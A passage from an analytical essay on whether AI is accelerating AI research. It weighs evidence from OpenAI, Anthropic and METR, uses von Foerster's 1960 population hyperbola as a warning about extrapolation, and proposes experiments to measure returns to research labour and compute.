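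In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous author gw (2026) argues for the first explanation in OpenAI's case. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the computing power it had built up in the meantime. Using this backlog would make loss fall sharply even without any help from AI. If gw is right, the pace should slow once OpenAI has used it up.

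Larger training runs seem a less likely explanation at Anthropic. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as writing that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. That figure excludes the computing power Anthropic used for experiments.

METR studied the causes of faster progress at Anthropic with access to internal evidence. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence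 METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes.

Cotra calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to produce this doubling. Capabilities depend on both software and the computing power used for training, so if only software sped up, it must have improved roughly two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much research labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the gain needed by late 2026 at roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff reported. More research labour could therefore explain the doubling whether r is above or below 1.

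In an entry added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. Progress at OpenAI doubled in pace in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason step by step and coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused the speed-up. Anthropic's progress doubled in pace only in late 2025, so it may have gained from the same kind of training later. Epoch AI also found that the earlier speed-up coincided with reasoning models, although it did not appear in every measure of capability. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should now continue steadily at the faster pace, whereas a growing contribution from AI would make it keep speeding up.

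Davidson drew only moderate conclusions about the feedback loop from METR's assessment. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he divides the loop into three stages:

- *From capability to labour.* More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed.
- *From labour to total effort.* More labour adds to research effort even if experiments are limited. Progress doubled without faster growth in training computing power, which counts against the most extreme form of bottleneck. It does not rule out a limit at several times the current pace.
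- *From effort to capability.* More effort produces better AI. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, which Davidson takes as a sign that progress had become somewhat easier.

The strongest new evidence concerns the first stage, but it is of little use for estimating r, which belongs to the third. Conclusions about the two stages also depend on each other, because the less of the speed-up someone attributes to AI, the more they must attribute to higher returns or to other inputs. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that "it could still go either way".

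Even with complete automation and fixed computing power, it could be hard to tell whether a system is above or below the threshold. With λ at 0.3, an r of 1.2 raises the growth rate by only 19 per cent over five doublings of software, while an r of 0.7 lowers it by 36 per cent. A loss record whose measured acceleration ranges from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the lines, is far too imprecise to detect a 19 per cent change.

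### The population equation of 1960

World population offers a completed test of extrapolating from a period of acceleration. The hyperbola that von Foerster and his co-authors, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published in *Science* in 1960 was

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to 1/ε, so each doubling of the population roughly doubled its growth rate.

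The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Equation, billions | Actual population, billions | Yearly growth implied by the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |

The world had more people than the equation predicted until the mid-1990s, more than thirty years after the article appeared, so anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast too cautious. But the actual growth rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s, fell below the equation's rate by the mid-1970s, and is now below 1 per cent. The change showed in the growth rate about two decades before it showed in the total, which is a reason for forecasters to track g as well as A.

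The immediate cause was a fall in births, from about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two today. Child mortality had fallen, women had more education and access to contraception, and people increasingly chose smaller families.

The economist Michael Kremer had explained the earlier acceleration in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He reasoned that a larger population contains more people who might invent something, and that everyone can use a new idea, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. In pre-industrial societies, better technology produced more food, and the population grew until incomes fell back towards subsistence. The larger population then produced more ideas. Ord recounts Kremer's finding that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over most of the past million years, as the theory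 predicts.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The regions that started with more land, and so could support more people, had more advanced technology when Europeans reached them around 1500. This gave him evidence for the mechanism, that larger populations develop technology faster, as well as for the curve.

His model also includes the later slowdown. Once incomes rise far enough, further increases lead people to have fewer children, so better technology no longer produces a larger population. World population stopped following the hyperbola because this link in the feedback loop broke, even though technology kept improving. The corresponding link in the software model is E = cA, the assumption that doubling the software level doubles research effort. This assumption could fail if experiments became the bottleneck or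 if developers used their chips for something else, and past data on r would not show in advance that it was about to fail.

### What experiments could measure

Even perfect data on r would cover only the software levels developers have already reached and, by Ord's argument about finite ranges, could not determine how software will grow in the long run. Such data could show whether growth is likely to speed up over the next few doublings, and several proposed experiments would make that judgement more reliable.

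Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments. The results would show how much extra labour speeds up progress when computing power is fixed, and whether plentiful labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Because this would be expensive, they propose a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of human labour.

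The easiest way to estimate how research progress responds to labour and computing power is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Suppose a manager answers that doubling the researchers would make progress 1.25 times as fast, and doubling both would make it 1.5 times as fast. The response to labour alone, λ, is then 0.32, and the combined response is 0.58. These answers would still be opinions, but about the quantities the model needs.

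A separate randomised trial could give some researchers a more capable model than others and measure how much more they achieve. This would replace staff's estimates of their own productivity, which are the weakest part of the calibration. Companies could also test old and new training methods at several scales to distinguish improvements that work with fixed computing power from those that require larger training runs.

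Short experiments of this kind would not measure β, which describes how quickly progress gets harder, because the software would barely improve while they ran. Estimating β requires records covering several generations of AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much computing power they have used to train each model since 2024, and how they split their research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI. Companies would also need to publish a price index for these inputs, because wages and the price of computing power change at very different rates.
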